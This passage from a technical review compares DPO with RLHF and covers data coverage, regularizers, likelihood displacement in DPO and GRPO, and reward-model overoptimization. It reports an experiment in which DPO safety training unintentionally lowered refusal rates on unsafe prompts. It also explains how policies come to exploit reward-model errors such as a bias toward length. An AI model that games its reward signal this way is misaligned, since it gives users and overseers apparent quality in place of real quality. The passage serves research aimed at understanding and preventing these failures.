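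This seems to conflict with Swamy and colleagues' result that the two methods have the same optimal solutions for any set of pairs. The difference comes from the zero probability, which would require y₃ to have an infinite implicit reward. Ordinary reward models don't output infinite scores, but a language model's output layer doesn't normally give any response a probability of exactly zero either.

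So suppose the reference probabilities are about (0.5, 0.5, 0.000001), with β = 0.1. The KL divergence of the bad policy is now finite:

0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.000001) ≈ 12.2

Multiplying by β gives a penalty of only about 1.2 reward units. A reward model that overrates y₃ by somewhat more than this can lead RLHF to the same policy. If it scores y₃ about 1.5 points above y₁, and y₂ far below both, the optimal RLHF policy is (0.1, 0, 0.9). This lead means predicting that y₃ would beat y₁ in 82 percent of comparisons, which is a plausible mistake about a response unlike anything in the training data. With β = 1, the lead would have to be about 15 points.

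RLHF would also have to sample y₃. The starting policy produces it about once in a million samples, so its high score might never affect PPO training. This rarity offers less protection when many bad responses share a feature that the reward model overrates, such as length, because the policy will produce some of them.

Xu and colleagues accept that reward models, like DPO, overrate responses missing from the data, and both favored some such responses in their synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one of these from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept them unlikely and learned the optimal policy. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty for PPO's success. But if the other responses shrink in proportion, a rise from 0.11 to 0.23 adds only about 0.06 to the KL divergence, so the penalty would have little effect on it. PPO may have succeeded simply because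 the reward model scored the correct responses higher. A KL penalty is much less effective against bad responses that the reference model already writes fairly often than against those it almost never produces.

### What the data have to cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give a more general account of the difference. They point out that earlier counterexamples put no limit on the error in DPO's implicit reward. In their own counterexample, the true reward is bounded and the implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most ε over the reference model's responses.

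DPO can still fail when the implicit reward is almost perfect on every response the reference model can produce. Suppose the reference model never produces y₃, and the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, that error multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5 percent goes to y₃, the only other response, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

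To rule this out, offline DPO needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage, which means that for some constant C, no policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability. Since a policy could give one response every time, the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. When this holds, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a multiple of C√ε. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for IPO and expect the same of other offline direct methods.

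Online RLHF has a weaker requirement, because the limit C only has to hold for policies close to the reference model. The argument assumes that every score from the reward model lies between −R and R. The optimal RLHF policy must do at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. The gain in average score is at most 2R, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R / β

Policies outside this limit don't matter, even if the data cover them badly. Song and colleagues note that the same counterexample would also apply to RLHF if the reward model's scores were unbounded. They consider bounded scores a reasonable assumption because developers routinely clip or normalize the reward model's output, while DPO has no equivalent step for the implicit reward of a response that never appears in training.

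Sampling matters because the KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over the policy's own responses. If the reference probabilities are again (0.5, 0.5, 0.000001) and the policy has drifted to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), a tenth of the policy's samples are y₃. Each of these adds a term of log(0.1 / 0.000001), or about 11.5, to the average, which comes to about 1.06. Samples from the reference model would almost never include y₃, and they can estimate only the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is about 0.11 here. An offline dataset is therefore unlikely to reveal that the policy has started to produce a response that the reference model hardly ever produces.

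The theorem doesn't guarantee a large advantage for RLHF. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. A policy that always writes y₃ has a KL divergence of 13.8, which is within the limit, so both methods need C to be about a million. With β = 1, the same reward model could raise the odds of y₃ over y₁ by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, and y₃ would stay negligible. So how much better RLHF's guarantee is depends on β, the range of the scores, and sampling.

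### When missing responses should gain probability

Moving probability to responses outside the data can be right, since the best answer may not be in the dataset. An example adapted from Song and colleagues describes three responses by two features, with y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (½, ½) and y₃ = (0, 1). The true reward is the first feature plus 10 times the second, so the three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The data compare only y₁ and y₂, and the reference model is uniform.

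With enough comparisons, a fitted reward that is linear in the features values the second feature 9 points more than the first, which also determines the score of y₃. With β = 10, the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 20, 31 and 49 percent. Both stored responses have become less likely, and y₃, the best response, has become more likely although no annotator saw it. DPO reaches the same policy if its implicit reward has the same linear form.

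Song and colleagues tested this with 100 responses described by 16 features, using preference pairs from only 50 of them. Both RLHF and DPO made the best response, which was missing from the data, more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. They then ran DPO on 500 responses with no shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another. The missing responses again became more likely on average, but this time the data contained no evidence that they were good.

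A real language model lies between these cases because it applies what it learns from some responses to others, but not always correctly. The result depends on how the implicit reward generalizes, and its sensitivity to exact wording affects this. A remedy that kept the model from ever making missing responses more likely would also prevent useful generalization.

### Penalizing drift with or without new samples

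Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's responses. These responses need no labels, so HyPO requires no reward model or judge. Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models and three random seeds.

| Model size and measure | DPO | HyPO |
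|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, win rate (%) | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, win rate (%) | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |

When Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7 percent for HyPO and 28.4 percent for DPO. The samples HyPO generates during training carry no preference information, so the improvement must come from better regularization. HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's had in earlier work, and Song and colleagues suggest that the explicit reward function may generalize better. HyPO is also more complex than DPO, because the policy has to generate text throughout training.

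*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) avoids the sampling. It rewrites the DPO loss over all possible responses as two terms, one that uses the preference labels and a regularizer that doesn't need them. Ordinary DPO computes both terms on the stored pairs alone. If the regularizer covers every response and an optimal policy exists, that policy changes the probability of every missing response by the same factor relative to the reference model. The factor is higher for preferred responses and lower for dispreferred ones.

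Nobody can compute the regularizer over every possible response, so the method treats all responses missing from the data as a single response, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the responses in the data. This gives the responses in the data a fixed baseline. But it constrains only the total probability of the missing responses, so probability can still move from good missing responses to bad ones.

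### A stronger penalty than KL

The KL penalty was small in the example with a reference probability of one in a million because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. For the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9), the average ratio over the policy's responses is about 810,000. With β = 0.1, the penalty rises from 1.2 reward units to about 81,000.

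Their direct method, χPO, changes one part of the DPO loss. In the margin, it replaces log(π/π_ref) with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

and it clips large margins. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Under the new penalty, the limit is on the order of 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

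Huang and colleagues chose the chi-squared divergence because it limits how much a reward's errors can grow. If a reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, its average error on another policy's responses is at most proportional to the square root of 1 plus the divergence between that policy and the reference model. Penalizing the divergence therefore penalizes uncertainty about the reward.

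In an example with four responses, the reference model gives A a probability of ½, B and C 1/(2n) each, and D the rest, where n is the number of pairs in the data. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The method chooses between this reward function and one other, which swaps the values of B and C. With 1,000 pairs, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, so the method may choose the wrong one.

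If it does, and β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless response C a probability of 96 percent. The policy with the new penalty gives C about 0.5 percent and the safe response A about 99 percent. RLHF with a KL penalty would fail in the same way as DPO if its reward-model training selected the wrong candidate, so the weakness is in the objective they share. Huang and colleagues also analyze RLHF with a chi-squared penalty and obtain strong guarantees. A larger β would help in this example, but they construct a harder one in which no value of β works for DPO.

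They prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, however poorly the data cover other responses. This is a weaker requirement than global coverage, but the theorem has other conditions:

- The stored responses come from the reference model.
- The policy class contains the optimal policy under the new penalty.
- No policy in the class can give any two responses implicit rewards that differ by more than a fixed limit.

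Much depends on the last condition, because χPO still computes its loss only on stored responses. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that DPO and a broad family of related losses, including χPO, can be derived from either a penalty over all responses or a penalty over only the responses in the data. Both derivations give the same loss, so minimizing it can't guarantee that the penalty covers all responses. Clipping in the χPO loss doesn't solve this, because it too applies only to stored pairs.

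### Pessimism about uncertain responses

The chi-squared penalty is one form of pessimism, the offline reinforcement learning principle of treating poorly covered responses as worse than they appear. A simpler form adds a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO to keep responses from a trusted source likely. The known guarantees for this simpler method require a convex policy class, which language models do not have, and Huang and colleagues show that the method can fail without convexity.

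Both approaches also require at least rough knowledge of where the stored responses came from. This is a problem for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, some of them proprietary. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method called PEPO that doesn't need this information. It splits the preference pairs into several subsets and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more conservative DPO loss. To generate text, it adjusts the policies' probabilities to make them comparable, gives each response the lowest of them, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

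Suppose two policies assign probabilities (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) to the three responses. Ignoring the adjustment, PEPO takes the lowest probability for each response, (0.3, 0.1, 0.05), and rescales these to about (0.67, 0.22, 0.11). Response y₃ gets 11 percent, rather than the 33 percent it would get from averaging, because only one policy assigned it a high probability. PEPO should therefore work well when different runs shift probability to different missing responses, as in the toy task. It would help less if every policy inherited the same mistake from the shared starting model.

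The guarantee covers only the tabular case, in which the policy stores a separate probability for every response to every prompt. The bound also grows with the number of prompts and possible responses, so it is of little use for estimating how many pairs a language model would need. Barla and colleagues say the most important open problem is to prove a similar guarantee for general policy classes without knowledge of the data's source.

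### How the remedies performed in later tests

Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred the trained models' AlpacaEval 2 responses to the starting model's. They report each method's result at its best epoch (full pass through the data).

| Starting model | PEPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO with a supervised loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
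| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

PEPO did best, which the paper attributes to the unknown source of the responses, since this breaks the assumptions of the other two methods. The paper also says the gap narrows when the responses come from the reference model. But PEPO combines several policies whenever it generates text, which could improve the results regardless of where the responses came from. Generating this way also takes longer than using one policy. Using too many policies made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each policy trained on less data.

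Pipano and colleagues compared χPO with DPO and with their own loss, SquaredPO, which regularizes a response more strongly as its probability falls. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with the starting model's.

| Epochs | DPO (%) | χPO (%) | SquaredPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

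After one epoch, the three methods were about equal and barely better than the starting model. With more training, DPO became much worse, χPO slipped slightly, and SquaredPO held steady. The stronger regularizers limited the damage from overtraining but didn't produce a better model than one epoch of DPO. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so SquaredPO might do better with tuned settings.

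## Why preferred responses can become less likely during training

Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the preference loss improves, can be large. Suppose β = 0.1 and training starts from the reference model:

| Response | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Implicit reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −20 | −25 | −0.5 |
| Dispreferred | −22 | −37 | −1.5 |

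The margin rises from 0 to 1, so the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. But the preferred response is now e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent, as likely as before. Log-probabilities of −15 for the preferred response and −27 for the rejected one would give the same loss and make the preferred response 148 times as likely as before.

The preferred response started with a probability of about two in a billion, so its decline frees almost no probability for other responses. The decline matters if similar good responses also become less likely and worse ones become more likely instead. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

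### How one response pulls down the other

DPO raises one log-probability and lowers the other by changing the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. A training step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

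preferred: ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

dispreferred: ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²

If ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 4 and the inner product is 1.5, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by −0.5 and that of the dispreferred response by −2.5. Both fall, but the margin between them grows by 2. Researchers call this coupling gradient entanglement, according to the review of earlier work in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

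The preferred response can become less likely in this way only if g_l is longer than g_w. Unlikely tokens tend to produce large gradients, so this condition becomes easier to meet as training makes the dispreferred response less likely.

Razin and colleagues studied what makes the two gradients overlap in a language model. In their analysis, training adjusts both the hidden representation h and each token z's output weight vector W_z. When the preferred response w and the dispreferred response l are single tokens, training moves h along W_w − W_l. This changes the raw score of any token z in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩.

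For example, suppose a model should prefer "no" to "never". One coordinate of the token vectors represents agreement, and "no" and "never" have the same values in all the others. The difference between their vectors then points toward agreement, because "no" is the less negative of the two. One small step of size δ has these effects:

| Answer | Agreement coordinate | Probability before | Change in raw score | Change in log-probability |
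|---|---|---|---|---|
| no (preferred) | −2 | 0.6 | −2δ | −0.6δ |
| never (dispreferred) | −3 | 0.2 | −3δ | −1.6δ |
| yes | 2 | 0.2 | +2δ | +3.4δ |

The difference between the vectors for "no" and "never" cancels what they have in common, and the remaining direction favors "yes". In general, the preferred token's probability falls more when its vector is similar to the dispreferred token's, and when other likely tokens have vectors that point in the direction of W_w − W_l, the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. Those other tokens gain the most probability.

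The table leaves out the updates to the token vectors. These raise "no" and lower "never", which works against the decline. If the hidden representations stayed fixed, these would be the only updates, and a preferred one-token response would always become more likely.

### Tests with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred token and one dispreferred token. The table shows averages over ten runs with different prompts. "Variants" are tokens that differ only in capitalization or a leading space.

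| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token before | Lowest probability during training | Similar tokens that gained | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Variants of "yes" | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | A variant of "no" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Variants of "yes" | None listed |
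| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Variants of "yes" | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, displacement was mostly harmless. For example, Llama almost stopped writing "Yes" but wrote "yes" instead. When the answers had similar meanings, probability often shifted to an answer with the opposite meaning, as in the example with "no" and "never".

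Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to training on many pairs or long responses, or to the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues found displacement in tests with one prompt and one-token answers. They also found it when they skipped the fine-tuning and when they used IPO instead of DPO. Those factors may make displacement worse, but it can occur without them.

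### Measuring similarity between longer responses

In longer responses, the updates to the token vectors can also cause displacement. When training lowers a token at some point in the dispreferred response, the update also affects points in the preferred response with similar hidden representations. Razin and colleagues derived a formula that adds up these effects over all pairs of positions, each with its own coefficient. The coefficients were mostly positive in the models they examined, so they set them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

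CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden representations before each token of the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the dispreferred response. The score is the inner product of H_w and H_l minus the squared length of H_w. The inner product measures how strongly pushing down the dispreferred response also pushes down the preferred one, and the squared length measures how strongly pushing up the preferred response reinforces it. A higher score predicts a larger drop in the preferred response's likelihood.

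If H_w = (3, 1) and H_l = (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10 = −4. If H_l is (4, 1), the responses are more alike and the score is 3. If H_l is (6, 2), it points in the same direction as H_w but is twice as long, and the score is 10. Response length affects the score because hidden representations usually have positive inner products, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms. In pairs with high scores, the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one.

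To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement. The first was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other. The second compared only the final hidden representations.

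### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in safety training, using unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these prompts, each wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

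DPO on these pairs made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Safety training often trades some helpfulness for more refusals, but the only goal here was to make the models refuse.

For over 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs resembled "no" against "never". Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

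Using an explicit reward model to label the ties did not prevent the problem. Results were similar when Razin and colleagues broke the ties at random. The reward model only ranked stored pairs and never scored the harmful responses that became more likely during training.

They compared three remedies:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Refusal rates rose above their starting level. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again.
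- **An added supervised loss.** They kept all the pairs and added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. This prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering.
- **Different data.** They trained on responses that came from a varied set of models and that people had labeled. The preferred responses became more likely, and the refusal rate did not drop.

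Filtering did better than the supervised loss, although it discarded at least 85 percent of the data. Pairs in which both responses refused or both complied tended to have high CHES scores, so the filter mostly removed pairs that carried no information about whether to refuse. This may explain part of its advantage. A developer could remove many of those pairs using only the judge's labels.

ComPO, the method introduced in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is meant to use difficult pairs instead of discarding them. It makes small random changes to the policy, checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and combines the results into an update direction. A change that lowers the probability of both responses fails the check, even if it widens the gap between them. ComPO improved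 on existing direct methods in several model families, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement.

### When some decline is expected

Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before they run DPO. Rafailov and colleagues repeat an argument from *From r to Q* (2024) that the preferred responses should then become less likely on average. If the reference model matches the distribution of preferred responses, their average log-ratio is

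E[ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is zero when training begins and negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Suppose two preferred responses each start with a probability of 0.5 and training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. One log-probability rises by 0.47 and the other falls by 0.92, so the average falls by 0.22 even though the policy may have learned which response is better.

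In their summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that as the preferred responses became less likely, win rates first rose and then fell. They conclude that some decline in likelihood may be necessary for improvement. The likelihood of the preferred responses is a poor guide to when training should stop, because it falls while the policy improves and keeps falling after the policy starts to get worse.

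The equation applies to any policy, including one trained by RLHF, so a lower average likelihood for the preferred responses is not by itself evidence that skipping the reward model did harm.

However, an expected decline can still be catastrophic. In the refusal experiment, the model had written both responses in each pair, and most pairs were ties, so the preferred responses were close to ordinary samples from the reference model. The equation predicts a decline in that case too, but not which responses will become more likely. Many of the responses that gained probability were harmful.

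In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer another reason why a model can improve while its preferred responses become less likely: a few tokens can cause a large fall in the likelihood of a whole response. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and measured how the log-probability of each token changed. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop within a response was typically around 10. A drop of 10 on a single token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the policy still favors almost all of the other tokens.

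### Losses built to resist displacement

*Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes displacement as a structural result of the gradients that DPO, IPO and similar losses share. Several 2026 papers therefore change the loss.

Im and colleagues add a penalty on changes in the combined probability of the two responses:

λ · ( log [ ( p(y_w) + p(y_l) ) / ( p_ref(y_w) + p_ref(y_l) ) ] )²

Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The geometric mean adjusts for length; without it, the probabilities of long responses would be tiny and unstable. If each response in the pair at the start of this section has 20 tokens, the penalty is 0.21λ when training ends at log-probabilities of −25 and −37, but only 0.002λ when it ends at −15 and −27. The preference loss is the same in both cases, so the penalty favors making the preferred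 response more likely.

In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20 percent in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9 percent. It mainly reduced extreme drops in the probability of single tokens and changed the rest of the distribution little. Geometric means do not add up to 1 over all responses, so the penalty does not literally conserve probability and may not stop it from moving among responses outside the data.

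Pipano and colleagues instead derive a condition that a loss should meet to resist displacement. They consider penalties that sum π_ref · f(t) over the responses, where t is the ratio π/π_ref. The KL penalty uses f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If the sum covers every possible response, the ratios can't all be 0.37, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But the DPO loss is also consistent with a penalty on only the responses in the training data, and that penalty is smallest when the probability of each one has fallen 63 percent from its value under the reference model.

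They prove that if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as every response in the data, the best policy under the restricted penalty gives each response in the data at most 37 percent of its reference probability. This means the DPO loss permits displacement, though training need not end at such a policy. To rule out this outcome, Pipano and colleagues require f to have its minimum at t = 1 or above.

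Their loss, SquaredPO, meets this condition with f(t) = (log t)²/2. It replaces log t in the margin with (log t)/t. To reach a margin of 1 with β = 0.1 while leaving the preferred response's probability unchanged, DPO has to make the dispreferred response about 22,000 times less likely. SquaredPO only has to reduce it to 17 percent of its original probability, so it needs much less of the pressure that makes the preferred response less likely.

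The new expression also peaks at t = e, so SquaredPO stops encouraging the preferred response once it is about 2.7 times as likely as before. In the paper's experiments, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO on standard benchmarks.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, work with models that answer questions about images, where the preferred and dispreferred responses often share correct words, such as the names of objects in the picture. Their loss multiplies the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which shrinks once the margin between the two implicit rewards passes a target. If the implicit reward is −0.5 for the preferred response and −1.5 for the dispreferred one, and the target is 0.4, the coefficient is (−0.5 − 0.4) / (−1.5) = 0.6.

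When two responses begin with the same words, the shared opening contributes equally to both implicit rewards in DPO and cancels out. With the change and a coefficient of 0.6, the opening keeps 40 percent of the upward push on its likelihood. Huang and colleagues found that their loss reversed the decline in the likelihood of preferred responses and generally did better than DPO, IPO and SimPO on tests of hallucination and general ability.

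### What a supervised loss leaves unprotected

Adding a supervised loss is the most direct remedy, because it trains the policy to keep the preferred response likely. In the gradient example, the preferred response changed by −0.5 and the dispreferred one by −2.5. If we add a supervised step half as strong as the preference step, the changes become 0 and −1.75, so the whole margin comes from the decrease in the dispreferred response.

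In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B trained with a length-normalized DPO loss and a supervised loss on the preferred responses. The average log-probability per token of the preferred responses changed by less than 0.08, while that of the dispreferred responses fell by about 14. This drop accounted for more than 96 percent of the margin between the two. The margin also depended on numerical precision. It was about 7 in the 4-bit format used for training and about 3 in a more precise format.

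Keeping the preferred responses likely did not protect everything else. Yuan tested the model on three tasks involving company filings, with eight training runs:

| Task | Did the preference data cover it? | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in log-probability per token of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a passage | No | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Writing a structured tool call | Yes | −3.52 | −1.04 |
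| Choosing one of five labels for a query | No | −30 | −1.47 |

On the labeling task, the probability of each token in the correct answer fell to about 23 percent of its earlier value. Most of the preference pairs favored long, detailed answers over shorter ones with the facts removed, whereas the labeling task required only a short label. The policy may have applied the preferred style to a task where that style was wrong. Yuan did not run the same training without the supervised loss, so it isn't clear whether that loss reduced the damage, contributed to it or made no difference.

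### Displacement in reinforcement learning

A preferred response can also become less likely under RLHF, even with a perfect reward model. The formula for the optimal policy gives

log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

A response loses probability whenever its reward is below β log Z(x), a kind of average reward over everything the reference model might write, weighted toward the best responses. An annotator's choice shows only that the preferred response was better than one alternative, so that response should become less likely if the policy can write something better. In RLHF, the probability moves toward responses that the reward model scores highly, but offline DPO does not score the responses that gain probability.

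Recent experiments show that reinforcement learning can also lower good responses by accident. Most of them use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their scores. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, show that when answers are simply right or wrong, GRPO is a form of preference training between the correct and incorrect responses. If a share p of the group is correct, the advantages are

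correct: √( (1 − p) / p )  incorrect: −√( p / (1 − p) )

When six out of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore strongly pushes down the probability of a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right.

Deng and colleagues measured how single GRPO updates affected small models answering math questions. They reset the model before each question so no update could affect the next measurement. On some questions, the correct responses gained little probability or became less likely, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on incorrect responses, many of the gains became several times larger.

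The explanation extends the one for DPO. Incorrect responses often contain correct steps, and penalizing the whole response also makes those steps less likely in correct responses. In one example, the question was how many odd primes are below 30. An incorrect response listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized the correct list of primes as much as the mistake.

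Higher likelihood for correct responses did not always bring higher accuracy. After full training with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 41.1 percent for GRPO and 39.8 percent for a version without the penalties. Deng and colleagues reached 41.9 percent by removing or weakening the penalties only for tokens whose hidden representations closely matched those in correct responses. Across the models they tested, this method improved on GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

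The number of samples may also matter. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that with small groups, GRPO concentrates its penalties on the few wrong answers it sampled, so the policy learns to avoid those particular answers instead of wrong answers in general.

### Displacement that grows until training collapses

Displacement can be much more severe when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. In a typical run, the reward rose while the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat until about step 60 and then slowly declined. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed. At that stage, a single update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions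 tested.

By step 140, about 60 percent of the incorrect responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalized these good searches along with the mistakes that followed. As the responses became less likely, their gradients grew, which made the next drop in likelihood larger.

Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when a correct response, or one with zero advantage, contains a step that has become less likely. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 training steps in all four models, while training with the penalty remained stable. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.480 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.350 for the best version before the collapse under ordinary GRPO. This is good evidence that displacement contributes to the collapse,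 but the penalty also makes the policy change more slowly in general, which could itself stabilize training.

Earlier studies found PPO more stable than GRPO in this setting. One possible reason is that PPO's value function can give different parts of a response different advantages, so a good search doesn't have to receive the full penalty for a bad final answer. If so, the severity of displacement depends on both how the algorithm assigns credit and whether there is an explicit reward.

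### What fresh samples change

These results show that fresh samples alone do not prevent a good response from becoming less likely, but they do allow a judge to catch a bad response that has become more likely. If training a model to prefer "no" to "never" raises the probability of "yes" to 30 percent, about three in ten fresh samples will be "yes", and a competent judge will mark them down.

Fresh samples also limit how far training lowers the probability of a dispreferred response. An offline dataset keeps including the same response even after the model has become extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that generates its own training data soon stops producing that response, so training stops lowering its probability. This works only if the samples are renewed during training. In the refusal experiment, the model wrote its own training responses only once, before DPO began.

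*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) supports this account with a theorem about GRPO. Under mild assumptions, repeated training raises the total probability of a correct answer above the reference model's. Individual correct answers can still become less likely. If two correct answers start at 20 percent each and end at 60 and 10 percent, the second has lost half its probability even though the chance of a correct answer has risen from 40 to 70 percent. The theorem holds only when optimization errors are small, so it doesn't rule out the collapse seen with search tools.

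The GRPO experiments based rewards on whether an answer was correct, not on a reward model trained on human preferences. A learned reward model can correct displacement only if it gives low scores to the responses that gain probability.

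## Overoptimization with and without a separate reward model

A policy trained against a reward model learns to produce responses that score highly. Some of these are good, but others score highly only because the reward model overrates them. As optimization continues, overrated responses can make up more of the policy's output. The reward model's scores then keep rising while true quality stalls or falls.

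Random noise in the scores explains part of this. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, because noise accounts for the other point. Optimizing a policy for such scores improves its true quality by less than the scores rise, but never makes it worse.

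A decline requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding text after it stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) say in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they saw this in other experiments, and they expect errors of this kind to cause most of the decline they measured.

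### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Tracking true quality throughout training would take many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

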